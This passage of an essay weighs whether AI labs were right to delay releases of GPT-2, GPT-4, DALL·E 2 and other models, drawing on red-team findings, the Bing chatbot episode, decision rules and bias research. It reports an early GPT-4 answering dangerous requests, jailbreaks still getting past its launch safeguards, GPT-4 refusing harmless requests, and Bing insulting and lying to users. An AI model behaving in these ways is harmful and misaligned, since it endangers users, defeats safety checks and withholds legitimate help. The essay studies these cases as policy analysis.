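3. Describe the existing defences. Social media platforms can remove the pictures, and a nonprofit helps them coordinate.
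4. Look for evidence of added risk. Users can train an open image model further to depict a particular person, and once somebody shares the adapted model, people with no special skill can use it.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself. Many image models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can stop them from spreading, though platforms can crack down on models adapted for abuse.
6. State the assumptions. One is that people will go on misusing the models already released, even if later ones have better safeguards.

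Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models posed a considerable marginal risk for such images. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, based on the evidence available in early 2024. They also found that six of the seven earlier misuse studies they examined had not completed all the steps. Those six studies could still be right, but on their own they could not show that open models had increased the danger.

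The method has gaps that matter when deciding whether to delay a release. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that it omits risks nobody has thought of and does not count what the public loses when a developer withholds a model.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that people would use a new model to do harm 100 times a month, but only 20 times a month after the lab had spent six months on safeguards. If the lab releases the model at once and adds the safeguards when they are ready, people do harm 600 times in the first six months. If it waits, they do none in that time, and in both cases they do harm 20 times a month afterwards. If the lab waits but improves nothing, people start doing harm 100 times a month six months later. If a rival already offers an equally capable model, people may use that one to do most of the 600 harms even if the lab waits.

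In practice nobody can fill in these numbers, partly because a successful precaution removes the evidence that it was needed. OpenAI's limits on realistic faces may have prevented many fake photographs in the summer of 2022, but there would also have been few fakes if few people had wanted to make them. The scarcity of fakes therefore doesn't prove whether the limits worked or were unnecessary. Critics and defenders both have to rely on indirect evidence, such as how a model behaved before its developer added safeguards, or what happened when another company released something similar with less care.

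### What OpenAI did with GPT-4 before releasing it

GPT-4 is the best example for comparing a model before and after a delay. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test it in August 2022 and launched it on 14 March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says the company spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before the launch. According to Fortune (2023), OpenAI spent the same six months fine-tuning the model for safety and ease of use, so the delay was partly for improving the product.

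More than 50 experts in fields including cybersecurity, biological risk and international security tried to get dangerous answers out of the model. The early version often gave them. It offered ways to launder money undetected, named websites selling unlicensed guns and answered a question about how to hide self-injury. The launch version refused all three requests and urged the person asking about self-injury to talk to a professional or someone they trusted.

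OpenAI first used a standard training method in which people rank a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. After this training, the model still complied with some dangerous requests, and it also refused some harmless ones, such as a question about where to find cheap cigarettes.

OpenAI then wrote detailed marking guides and had GPT-4 grade answers against them. In further training, it rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and answering safe ones. OpenAI also had its models rewrite forbidden requests into almost identical but harmless ones, so that it could train GPT-4 not to refuse those.

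By launch, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests that broke OpenAI's rules. On a standard set of prompts that tend to provoke offensive text, GPT-4 produced such text 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5.

These figures do not measure what the delay achieved, because they compare GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, an older model that the public already had in ChatGPT. Testing premise 4 would require comparing GPT-4 in August 2022 with GPT-4 in March 2023. For that comparison, OpenAI mainly offered examples, which it said it had picked to illustrate particular dangers. The examples show that the early version would answer some very harmful questions, but not how often.

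A dangerous answer also doesn't always add much danger. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a language model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but so can the web. This argument is weaker for self-harm. A person in distress who asks a chatbot gets one direct answer in the middle of a conversation, and the early GPT-4 would sometimes have given harmful advice. Families have linked later chatbots to suicides, so self-harm is the harm that the months of work most plausibly reduced.

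The launch version still had serious faults. It wrote an antisemitic message, in politer words, when asked for one that Twitter would not remove. Users could still get around its safeguards with carefully designed instructions (jailbreaks). OpenAI had built and tested the safeguards mostly in English, and warned that they would probably make mistakes in other languages.

The safety work on GPT-4 also depended on earlier releases. Most of the requests in the main safety training set came from people using OpenAI's products, with their consent. To reduce made-up facts, the company collected answers that ChatGPT users had flagged as false. If OpenAI had withheld every chatbot until it was safe, it would have had less material for making GPT-4 safe. This is good evidence for iterative deployment, the policy of releasing successive models early and learning from real use. But it supports releasing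 a weaker model first and taking time over the stronger one, which is roughly what OpenAI did.

OpenAI also worried that releasing GPT-4 could speed up competition between AI developers, the same concern Anthropic later gave as its reason for holding back Claude. OpenAI asked forecasters with good records in prediction contests how different launch plans might affect this acceleration. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce it, as would a quieter launch. OpenAI released GPT-4 anyway, describing its decision as a balance between limiting risk, enabling good uses and learning from the public.

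The forecast supports the idea that delay can slow a race, but only as a prediction. OpenAI called the method experimental and gave no figure for the effect's size. It had also learned from recent releases that a quiet launch may not help much when a model offers something new that anyone can use.

### The same model in Bing

In February 2023, about five weeks before GPT-4's launch, Microsoft opened a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. In a letter to Microsoft, the British data protection regulator, the ICO (2023), described the new Bing as "underpinned by OpenAI's GPT-4". OpenAI was still testing its own launch version on 10 March, so Bing probably started with an earlier one. The Bing chatbot is the closest case to a premature public release of GPT-4.

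Bing's replies soon included insults, lies, sulking, and claims to know who its enemies were, according to Business Today (2023), which also reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against rushing. Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*. It then needed several months of work before users could have long conversations without such outbursts. OpenAI was finishing some of the same work before its own launch.

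Yusuf Mehdi, the Microsoft vice president in charge of consumer marketing, defended the approach that month, telling Axios, "You have to get it out and test it with people" (quoted in NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*).

Microsoft had already tested a chatbot with users, however. According to posts Semafor found on a Microsoft forum, the chatbot told a user during a 2022 trial in India that she was "irrelevant and doomed". Another user wrote that the company should remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative answering these posts did not seem to know what the bot was. The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird* dated the tests to November and reported that they also took place in Indonesia.

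Mikhail Parakhin, a senior Microsoft executive, first said there had been "literally zero negative feedback of this type", then acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. Microsoft had about three months between the complaints and the launch but seems to have learned little from the complaints, and a delay can only make a model safer if someone reads the reports.

Accounts differ on which model the Indian users were talking to. In a June 2024 New York Times article, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said some OpenAI employees believed the test included an unreleased version of GPT-4. He had been told that Microsoft ran the test without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. At the time, a Microsoft spokesman denied this and said the tests had used no OpenAI models. Microsoft has separately written that the companies established the board's review process in 2021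 and applied it to GPT-4.

If Kokotajlo was right, some members of the public were using GPT-4 while OpenAI was supposedly withholding it. Microsoft's account would mean that its chatbot had similar problems with an older model, so GPT-4 was not the only cause.

Bing differed from OpenAI's GPT-4 in more than timing. Microsoft had connected the model to a search engine and written its own instructions for it, and it admitted users gradually, so comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of OpenAI's extra weeks.

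Even so, Bing gives some support to premise 4. A powerful model with unfinished safeguards reached the public, behaved badly, and seems to have caused mostly alarm and embarrassment. The support is limited because Microsoft shortened conversations within days and the period before OpenAI's launch was brief. The harms that families later attributed to chatbots came from weeks or months of long conversations, which Microsoft's five-turn limit prevented.

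### Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2

The two image models of 2022 contrast more sharply, because only OpenAI kept control of its model. Solaiman reports that OpenAI ran the filtered DALL·E 2 on its own servers and waited seven months after the first hosted release before letting other developers build on it through an API.

The leak cut short Stability AI's staged release of Stable Diffusion. Solaiman concluded from this that a developer who releases a model in stages must also prevent leaks. She added that serious research on a model's social effects generally takes several weeks and sometimes years, so Stability AI could not have learned much about them in 12 days even if it had been studying them.

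A longer trial might also have missed the worst problem, AI-generated child abuse images, which the Internet Watch Foundation first saw in the spring of 2023, more than half a year after the leak. Staged release works only if the harm appears between one stage and the next. Offenders probably would not have revealed how they wanted to use Stable Diffusion while it still ran on a company's servers, since many avoid hosted services for fear of being identified.

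For this pair, the length of the delay matters less than whether the company kept control of the parameters. The companies also chose different filters, but that difference was less important because a user of an open model can switch off its content filter. If Stability AI had waited another six months and then published the same parameters, offenders would most likely have started six months later. The company might have reduced the harm permanently by removing more sexual material from the training data, though users could have put some of it back by training the model further.

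OpenAI kept DALL·E 2's waitlist for about a month after Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, but the waitlist probably added little protection in that time. Someone determined to make forbidden pictures could use Stable Diffusion instead. Running an open model in 2022 took some skill and suitable hardware, though, and many people who would type a cruel request into a website would not have gone to that trouble. OpenAI's filters could still stop those people without a waitlist, because OpenAI could apply the same filters to everyone, as it did from September.

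### Two cautions that failed at Meta

Meta's Galactica shows what can happen when a company releases a model and only then reconsiders. In November 2022, Meta offered a public demo of the model, which it had trained on 48 million scientific articles. It withdrew the demo after two days, according to Andrew Ng's *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*. Semafor recalled that Galactica had produced a fake study on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, feared that such a model would produce scientific papers that sounded authoritative but were wrong.

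Ng would have started with limited trials. He also pointed out that a longer wait had no obvious end, because language models learn to produce likely text, and a false statement can be very likely. No one yet had a clear technical solution. OpenAI's work on GPT-4 brought an improvement four months later. The model scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on the company's own tests of factual accuracy, but it still made things up.

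ChatGPT appeared about two weeks after Galactica's launch, also made up facts, and stayed online. The public may have reacted differently for reasons beyond the models themselves. Meta presented Galactica as especially competent in science, where invented papers do particular damage, and Ng thought people would have given a less distrusted company more leeway. Meta's withdrawal cannot have prevented much false science, since a more popular source of it arrived so soon. But critics cannot count Galactica as a release that went well either, because two days is too short a trial.

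Meta tried to be more careful with LLaMA by requiring researchers to apply for access, but the model leaked, and by March 2023 the restriction had little effect. Kapoor and colleagues cite the episode as proof that developers can hardly enforce limits on who uses a model once they have shared its parameters.

The LLaMA leak is weak evidence about what an early release of GPT-4 would have done. The leak cut a precaution short and no notable incident seems to have followed, which appears to support the critics, but nobody could monitor what people did with the copies. The leak also added little risk because LLaMA had close substitutes, while GPT-4 in March 2023 had no equal that the public could download.

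### What the waiting changed

Delay most plausibly reduced harm when a lab used the time to improve a model it still controlled. OpenAI, for example, improved GPT-4's answers about self-injury and limited DALL·E 2's ability to produce sexual images and realistic faces. The improvement came from these safeguards, not the delay itself, so a lab that already had them could have released sooner at the same risk, but OpenAI did not have them ready for GPT-4 in August 2022.

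Delay could only have postponed other harms. Delaying an open model only postpones the abuse images that people make with it, unless the developer changes the model before publishing it. Delay would probably also have only postponed the race that Anthropic feared. OpenAI's forecasters expected a longer wait to slow other companies down, but did not predict that it would stop them.

In some cases, someone else had already released a comparable model. The last two months of GPT-2's staged release came after the group at Brown University had published its own full-size copy. Google kept its chatbot closed for months after ChatGPT's release, when waiting could no longer do much to prevent misuse.

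Premise 4 is therefore nearly right for GPT-2, since others released an equivalent model and no known harm came of it. For chatbots the evidence is mixed. Bing's chatbot suggests that releasing an unfinished GPT-4 would not have led to disaster within a few weeks, but the early test answers suggest that some vulnerable users would have been worse off over a longer period. Premise 4 is wrong for image models. The version that became public early caused serious harm, and the company that kept its model on its own servers could refuse the kinds of requests that led to that harm.

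## Judging the decision by what was known at the time

Even if an earlier release of GPT-2 would have done no harm, OpenAI was not necessarily wrong to wait. In step 6 of their argument, the critics move from an ex post judgement, made with everything known now, to an ex ante one, based only on what the decision-maker knew at the time or could have found out with reasonable effort. Someone whose house never burns down has, ex post, paid for fire insurance for nothing, but buying it was a mistake ex ante only if the premium was too high for the risk.

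Judging a decision by what was known at the time doesn't always favour caution. If a lab held back a chatbot only to avoid embarrassment, and the delay also spared some users harm, that benefit would have been luck.

### How knowing the outcome affects the judgement

People who know how something turned out tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff had students in Israel read a short passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, then asked them how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who had not been told the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Telling students a false outcome had a similar effect. Across all the events he tested, reporting an outcome raised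 its estimated probability by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

Fischhoff then asked other students to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and the gap was still 9.2 points. In his third experiment, which most resembles a critic judging a lab, students who had been told an outcome guessed how people without that knowledge had answered. Their guesses were 8.7 points higher than those of students who had not been told.

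Fischhoff also described a study of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Participants predicted what would happen and later tried to recall their predictions. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events that occurred, and lower probabilities to events that did not. Someone who worried about GPT-2 in 2019 but believes that nothing came of it may therefore remember worrying less than they did. Jack Clark, who believed by 2024 that the misuse had occurred, remembered more alarm than he had expressed at the time.

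Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. The successful study had 890 participants and found a moderately large effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found an effect of only 0.12. But *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's own review, reports that researchers have found the bias in many other experiments and real-world settings. It also reports that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct how things looked beforehand might reduce it. That is a good reason to judge the labs by what they wrote in 2019 and 2022 rather than by what anyone recalls.

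Outcome bias is a different mistake, in which people know what the odds were and still think worse of a decision because it turned out badly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate a doctor's decision to operate on a man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. On a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct), the students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. The researchers asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their ratings showed the bias too.

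Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments is closer to the case of a lab that waits. In it, a man took $200 over an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated his choice at 15.1 if they learned that the gamble would have lost, but at 9.3 if it would have won. He made the same choice and got the same $200 in both cases. Participants rated his choice lower because the option he had turned down would have gone well, and critics of the labs likewise say that releasing the models sooner would have gone well.

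Outcome bias has replicated better than Fischhoff's original experiment. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the medical study with 692 people and found a clear effect, even among those who said that outcomes should not matter.

Outcomes are still relevant despite these two biases, and Baron and Hershey accepted two legitimate uses for them. If outsiders cannot see what a decision-maker knew, they can treat a bad result as a hint that the decision was careless. People can also learn the odds from the results of a series of similar decisions, much as they can estimate how many cards in an unfamiliar deck are red by drawing from it. Critics of the delays can therefore use the later record to estimate how risky such releases are, but that estimate is only one part of judging a delay.

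### When a delay is worth its cost

A delay is worth its cost if the harm it can be expected to prevent is greater than what it costs:

p × r × H > C

Here p is the chance that releasing the model now will lead to serious harm, H is the size of that harm, and r is the share of it that the delay would avert. C is the total loss from the delay, including what users and researchers lose by waiting.

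Suppose the delay has a downside of 1 unit, releasing now could do 100 units of harm, and waiting would avert 30% of that harm. The delay would then prevent 30 units of harm if the danger is real, so waiting is worthwhile when the chance of harm is greater than 1 in 30, or about 3.3%. A lab could believe that the release would almost certainly go well and still be right to wait. The threshold depends heavily on the other numbers.

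| Size of harm (H) | Share averted (r) | Delay pays if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 3.3% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.3 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.33% |

(The cost of delay is 1 in every row.)

These numbers are invented, and the labs did not publish their own when they announced their delays. The rule still helps clarify what the two sides disagree about. Critics mostly argue that p was small, but a delay could still be justified if H was large. Defenders need to show more than a substantial p, because they must also show that the delay would have prevented a meaningful share of the harm.

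The share of misuse that withholding averts is easy to overestimate because it depends on who wants to misuse the model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) points out that withholding delays only people who cannot get a comparable model elsewhere. In its baseline example, a sophisticated adversary, such as a state agency or organised criminal group, takes an average of 1.05 years to find a substitute, while ordinary defenders take 1.43 years. After one year, the adversary has about a 61% chance of having a substitute and the defender about 50%. Withholding can therefore delay defenders longer than the most capable attackers.

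Commey chose these rates for illustration and did not measure them. He does not conclude that labs should release their models, because casual abusers usually have the fewest alternatives, and each of the four release policies he compares is best under some assumptions.

Restricting the early models probably did less to stop capable abusers than casual ones. A government that wanted GPT-2 could have paid for a copy, so the delay would have averted little of the foreign propaganda that worried Jeremy Howard. OpenAI aimed DALL·E 2's restrictions largely at people who might type a cruel request into a website. Few of them had another good image model before August 2022, so r was probably higher than for GPT-2.

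### Waiting in order to learn

The rule so far treats a delay as a way to reduce harm. A delay can also give a lab time to find out whether the model is dangerous. That time is most useful when the lab cannot undo the release.

Economists worked out the value of waiting by studying decisions about land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that uncertainty about environmental costs can be a reason to restrict an activity. A government that preserves a forest this year can still clear it next year, but clearing it is irreversible. So when the government expects to learn more about what the forest is worth, preserving it for now has an extra value that a simple comparison of average costs and benefits leaves out. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the argument mathematically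 and shows that this extra value is never negative. The value does not depend on the decision-maker disliking risk.

Suppose releasing a model would bring benefits worth 10, with a 5% chance that the model would also cause harm worth 100. Suppose also that waiting would reduce the benefits by 1.

| What the lab does | Result if the model is harmless (95%) | Result if it is harmful (5%) | Average |
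|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights now | 10 | −90 | 5 |
| Waits, learns nothing, then publishes | 9 | −91 | 4 |
| Waits, learns the truth, publishes only if harmless | 9 | 0 | 8.55 |
| Offers the model on its own servers now, withdraws it if harmful | 10 | −10 | 9 |

(The last row assumes that the lab notices the danger after a tenth of the harm has occurred, and that a model it withdraws brings no benefit.)

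Fisher defines the value of information as the difference between waiting with learning and waiting without it, which is 4.55 in the third row. The delay itself loses the lab 1, so it ends up 3.55 better off than if it had published at once. If it learns nothing, it ends up 1 worse off. OECD's *Quasi-option value* makes the same point about environmental decisions, that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved. It also cites a study of forests in Costa Rica in which the value of waiting mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary costs and benefits right.

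To justify a delay this way, a lab therefore has to say what it expects to learn and how. OpenAI could do so in 2019 because it asked outside researchers to test GPT-2 between releases. Stability AI would have found this harder, because a longer private trial of Stable Diffusion might not have revealed how offenders would use it.

The last row of the table supports the critics. If a lab can withdraw a model, releasing it may be the best way to learn about it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, found that society should adopt a technology such as generative AI gradually when it can learn about the risks over time. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, replied that this result depends on how society learns. If regulators discover harms by watching people use AI, faster adoption is generally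 better because the harms come to light sooner. The case for speed is even stronger if society can reverse the adoption.

Gans's argument applies well to chatbots that run on a company's servers, and OpenAI did learn much of what it needed for GPT-4 from users of earlier models. It applies poorly to models released with open weights, because a developer who discovers that such a model is harmful cannot take it back.

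### How many false alarms are too many

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies risks from AI, has defended warnings that turn out to be false. Her example is a lookout who warns a village about wolves. If losing the flock would be 100 times as bad as responding to an alarm, it is worth responding to as many as 99 false alarms to prevent one real attack. Most warnings about unlikely disasters should turn out to be false, even if the person giving them judges the risk perfectly.

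People had asked Grace whether AI safety researchers had cried wolf about earlier GPT models. She didn't know of anyone who had, but she thought that rushing to deny it wrongly implied that a single unfulfilled warning would be shameful. She proposed recording people's predictions and scoring them. OpenAI's 2019 announcement would be hard to score because the company described possible abuses without saying how likely they were.

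The rule for delays gives Grace's figure if the alarm prevents all of the harm (r = 1). If a delay averts only 30% of it, as assumed earlier, the limit falls to about 29 unnecessary delays for each necessary one. That is still far more than the number of models the labs held back around 2022.

One reader replied that the lookout and the neighbours may have different things at stake. A shepherd who could lose everything may find an alarm worthwhile at odds of 1 in 100, while neighbours who have to leave their work need odds of 1 in 10. The shepherd will then be right to raise some alarms that the neighbours are right to ignore. If the neighbours stop coming, later alarms won't protect anyone, including the shepherd.

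The same problem affects AI labs, though it can lead them to release a model either too late or too early. The rule should count harm to everyone, but a lab has reason to give more weight to harm to itself. A company that fears embarrassment may hold a model back for too long, because users and outside researchers bear much of the harm from the delay. If it is losing customers to a rival, it may release too early, because strangers will suffer most of the harm.

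### What quiet releases prove

Critics are right that a release without notable harm is evidence about the risk. The strength of that evidence depends on how many such releases there are and how large a risk people had in mind.

Suppose someone gives equal weight to two views, one that each release has a 5% chance of causing serious harm and the other that the chance is only 0.1%. A release without serious harm has a probability of 95% on the first view and 99.9% on the second, so seeing one barely helps to tell the views apart. After one such release, the weight on the 5% view falls from 50% to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.999), or about 49%. After twenty, the probabilities are raised to the twentieth power, giving 0.358 and 0.980, and the weight falls to about 27%.

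| Quiet releases in a row | Weight on the 5% view | Average estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 49% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 27% | 1.4% |
| 59 | 5% | 0.3% |

Releases that cause no serious harm can justify changing a decision to delay. If the harm from a release would be 200 times the harm from delaying it, and waiting averts 30% of the release's harm, delay is worthwhile when the risk is above about 1.7%. The person in this example should favour delay at first but should have changed their mind by the twentieth harmless release. A lab that kept making the same argument for delay after a long record of harmless releases would be ignoring evidence.

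Twenty releases without harm rule out a risk above roughly 14% per release with 95% confidence, because at 14% the chance of such a record would be about 5%. A risk of 5% or 10% per release remains possible, and either would be above the 3.3% threshold from the first example.

One harmful release is much stronger evidence than one quiet release, because serious harm is 50 times as likely under the 5% view as under the 0.1% view. If serious harm followed the 21st release, the weight on the 5% view would rise from 27% to about 95%. The abuse images made with Stable Diffusion are harm of this kind, so critics cannot count every image model release as quiet.

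The calculation also depends on releases being independent trials with the same risk, which they are not. Once one capable text generator is public, the next adds little that abusers did not already have, so its quiet release is partly a repeat of the last one. Several models may also share the same safeguards, and one method of defeating them could make all of those models dangerous at once. Labs choose what to release, so the models they think riskiest may never enter the count. Harm can also take time to appear. Stable Diffusion could have been counted as quiet at the end of 2022, a few months before the Internet Watch Foundation found its first AI-generated abuse images.

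Only earlier releases can count as evidence when judging a decision by what was known at the time. In February 2019 OpenAI had almost no record to go on, because nobody had released a text generator as capable as GPT-2. By 2022 the full GPT-2 had been public for more than two years without any known serious harm, and OpenAI had spent a long time watching how people used GPT-3. The case for holding back another text model of similar ability was therefore weaker than it had been in 2019. When OpenAI first showed DALL·E 2 to outsiders in April 2022, there was no comparable record for image models that good, so uncertainty was a better reason for caution with them than with text models.

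### The dispute over "outsized caution"

OpenAI's retrospective account of GPT-2 started the argument with Miles Brundage in March 2025. OpenAI attributed its caution to its earlier expectation of a sudden leap to artificial general intelligence. A lab that expects such a leap expects no gradual warning, so it can prepare only by practising on weak systems as if they were dangerous.

On this account, the delay could have been worthwhile even if GPT-2 was harmless, because it was practice for a later, more dangerous model. Critics who point to GPT-2's quiet release do not answer that argument. But OpenAI's wording made the delay sound like a mistake. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz quoted a version of the post that called the caution "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power; the word on OpenAI's page is now "outsized". He warned against concluding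 only that the company had looked silly, without working out exactly why the decision was wrong.

Brundage denied that this expectation played any part. According to Nolan, he called the GPT-2 release "100% consistent" with OpenAI's current policy of iterative deployment. He also asked what evidence there was that the caution was disproportionate, judged by what was known beforehand. He granted that a full release "prob. would have been OK" in hindsight, but denied that this made it a responsible choice given the information OpenAI had at the time.

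OpenAI's 2019 announcement mostly supports Brundage. In it, OpenAI cited specific fears of misuse and a wish to start a debate about publication rules. Starting that debate does resemble practising for later systems, but a lab could want such practice whether progress was sudden or gradual. Brundage helped make the decision and has a reason to defend it, and some of his colleagues may have expected sudden progress. But OpenAI's 2025 post cites no document from the time showing that this expectation decided the matter.

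Brundage's larger complaint was that the post seemed to put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to slow down. Requiring overwhelming evidence of danger is far too strict under the decision rule. If a delay is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 3.3%, a lab that delays only when it is 90% sure of harm will release many models it should have held back.

OpenAI's post does not explicitly set such a strict standard. It says the best time to act is before risks fully materialise, and that the company may limit future models to trusted users. Brundage objected to what the passage about GPT-2 implied. He was right on that narrower point, because the passage called the caution outsized without estimating the risk as it appeared in 2019.

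Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases models often and changes little each time. If a new system differs greatly from the last, experience with the old one is a weaker guide.

### What a lab owes if it delays

The critics' best reply is that if uncertainty alone were enough to justify a delay, it could justify any delay. Nobody can prove that a new model is safe, so a lab can always say that the risk might be above the threshold. If it insisted on 95% confidence that the risk was below 3.3%, it would need 89 releases in a row without a disaster, which it could not get while withholding its models. A standard that no model can meet is as unreasonable as one that requires proof of disaster before a lab may delay.

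A lab that delays a release should have to give reasons that others can check. It should have evidence that the harm is plausible and that waiting would reduce it. It should set a time limit, after which it must either release the model or justify the delay again. It should also name a condition for release, such as a filter that blocks a certain share of forbidden requests, so that outsiders can tell when the reason for the delay no longer applies. A lab can do all of this without certainty and before it has seen any harm.

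OpenAI only partly met this standard with GPT-2. It promised to discuss its strategy again after six months but set no release date, and it gathered most of its evidence after announcing the delay. It did better with DALL·E 2, whose rules named particular abuses, though it did not say in advance how good its filters had to be before it would open the model further. Google's Imagen team gave reasons but no date or test for release. Anthropic's condition for deploying Claude was a narrower gap between Claude and public models, but the company explained this only after ChatGPT came out, so outsiders could not have held it to that condition.

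## Whether the caution did harm of its own

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends partly on what people lose by waiting, and critics claim in premise 5 of their argument that people did lose something. They point to benefits users went without, research outsiders could not do, and lessons that only real use teaches. They also argue that cautious labs lost ground to less cautious rivals, and that unfulfilled warnings made later ones harder to believe. Some of these losses are documented, but others are guesses about what people would have done with a model they never had.

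### What users went without

Consumer surplus is the difference between the most a person would pay for something and what they actually pay. When a lab withholds a useful tool, people who would have used it lose that difference. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that generative AI gave Americans about $97 billion in consumer surplus in 2024. They compared this with the roughly $7 billion that OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google earned from such tools in the United States that year (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI*, 2025).

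In his slides, Collis multiplies 82.3 million users by $98 a month and by 12 months. The $98 is an average from a survey that asked people whether they would give up all AI tools for a month for a randomly chosen sum. About 44% would have done it for $1, while 12% would have refused $400, so a minority of keen users accounts for most of the total.

The offers were hypothetical, and Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues acknowledge in *What is Generative AI Worth?* (2026) that hypothetical answers may be biased. By contrast, researchers in an earlier study of Facebook carried out the choice of one participant in every 200 and paid people only if they stayed off the site for a month (*Accounting for free goods in GDP*, 2025). *What is Generative AI Worth?* also gives $98 as the average for July 2025, so the 2024 total seems to combine 2024's users with the value people put on the better models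 of 2025. In a smaller survey in December 2024, the median user wanted only 52 cents to go without AI for a month.

Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the annual surplus at $183 billion by July 2026. Half of that, about $90 billion, would be far too high an estimate of the cost of a six-month delay in 2022, when the models were weaker and the public had barely heard of them. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* (2023) found that 14% of US adults, or about 36 million people, had tried ChatGPT by March 2023, about three and a half months after its launch. About a third of them had found it extremely or very useful.

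Suppose Google or Anthropic had released a free chatbot in June 2022, six months before ChatGPT. The more realistic the assumptions about conditions that year, the smaller the estimated benefit of the earlier release.

| Assumption | Average number of US users | Value per user per month | Value over six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same users and value as in the 2024 estimate | 82.3 million | $98 | $48 billion |
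| As many users as had tried ChatGPT by March 2023 | 36 million | $98 | $21 billion |
| Use grows steadily from zero to that level | 18 million | $98 | $11 billion |
| The same growth, but each user gets a tenth of the value | 18 million | $9.80 | $1 billion |

Nobody seems to have surveyed users in 2022, so the tenth in the last row is a guess. A loss of $1 billion to $11 billion for American users is plausible, but it is an inference from later surveys.

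A six-month delay in 2022 is unlikely to have pushed every later improvement back by six months. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 before it launched ChatGPT, so a rival's earlier chatbot would probably not have brought GPT-4 forward by a full six months. The larger figures would be right if every improvement had been delayed that long, because people would then eventually lose half a year of benefits at today's level.

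Consumer surplus also leaves out harm to other people. If a teenager would pay to make fake nudes of a classmate, that adds to the total, and nobody subtracts the harm to the classmate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that, for reasons like this, their estimate is not a full account of welfare.

There is better evidence that early models were useful at work. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studied 5,172 customer support agents at a large software company. Some of them had a tool built on GPT-3 that suggested replies during chats with customers. The company introduced the tool mostly between the autumn of 2020 and early 2021. Agents got it at different times, so the study could compare those who had it with those who did not.

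The tool raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average, and by 30% for less skilled and less experienced agents. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as those with more than six months' experience without it. The most skilled agents gained little, and the quality of their chats fell slightly.

OpenAI still had a waitlist for GPT-3 at the time, but this company already had access to the model. The company limited the rollout itself because it had a fixed budget for the tool and only two people to train the agents. Its results suggest that other companies may have missed similar gains while they waited for access. But the tool's developer had also trained it on a large collection of past support chats, and nobody knows how many companies on the waitlist could have done the same.

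### What outsiders could not study

Researchers who cannot run a model cannot check its developer's warnings or use it to build defences. EFF made this complaint about GPT-2 in 2019, noting that OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before academic researchers could, and asked OpenAI to give academics full access. It cited BERT as an example of what openness could achieve. Google had published that language model less than six months earlier, and it had already led to a great deal of new research. EFF also argued that waiting would increase the danger, since powerful institutions would reproduce GPT-2 while everyone else still understood little about it.

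Howard thought the only practical defence against machine-written propaganda was to use the same tools to identify and answer it. He expected a large community to do this better than a few organisations, as volunteers had shown with Wikipedia. Until people could use such models, he wrote, the technology would remain "abstract and mysterious" to them, and they would be poorly placed to make decisions about it.

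Delaying the larger versions of GPT-2 did keep some researchers from studying them, though OpenAI gave selected researchers access between releases. No one knows what the excluded researchers would have discovered. Even OpenAI, with full access to the model, had not built a detector of GPT-2's text that was good enough to use alone by November 2019.

Google's image models are a better example of what outside scrutiny can achieve. The Imagen team withheld its model partly because of faults in LAION, a collection of pictures that outside researchers could audit because it was public. Nobody outside Google could examine Imagen that way.

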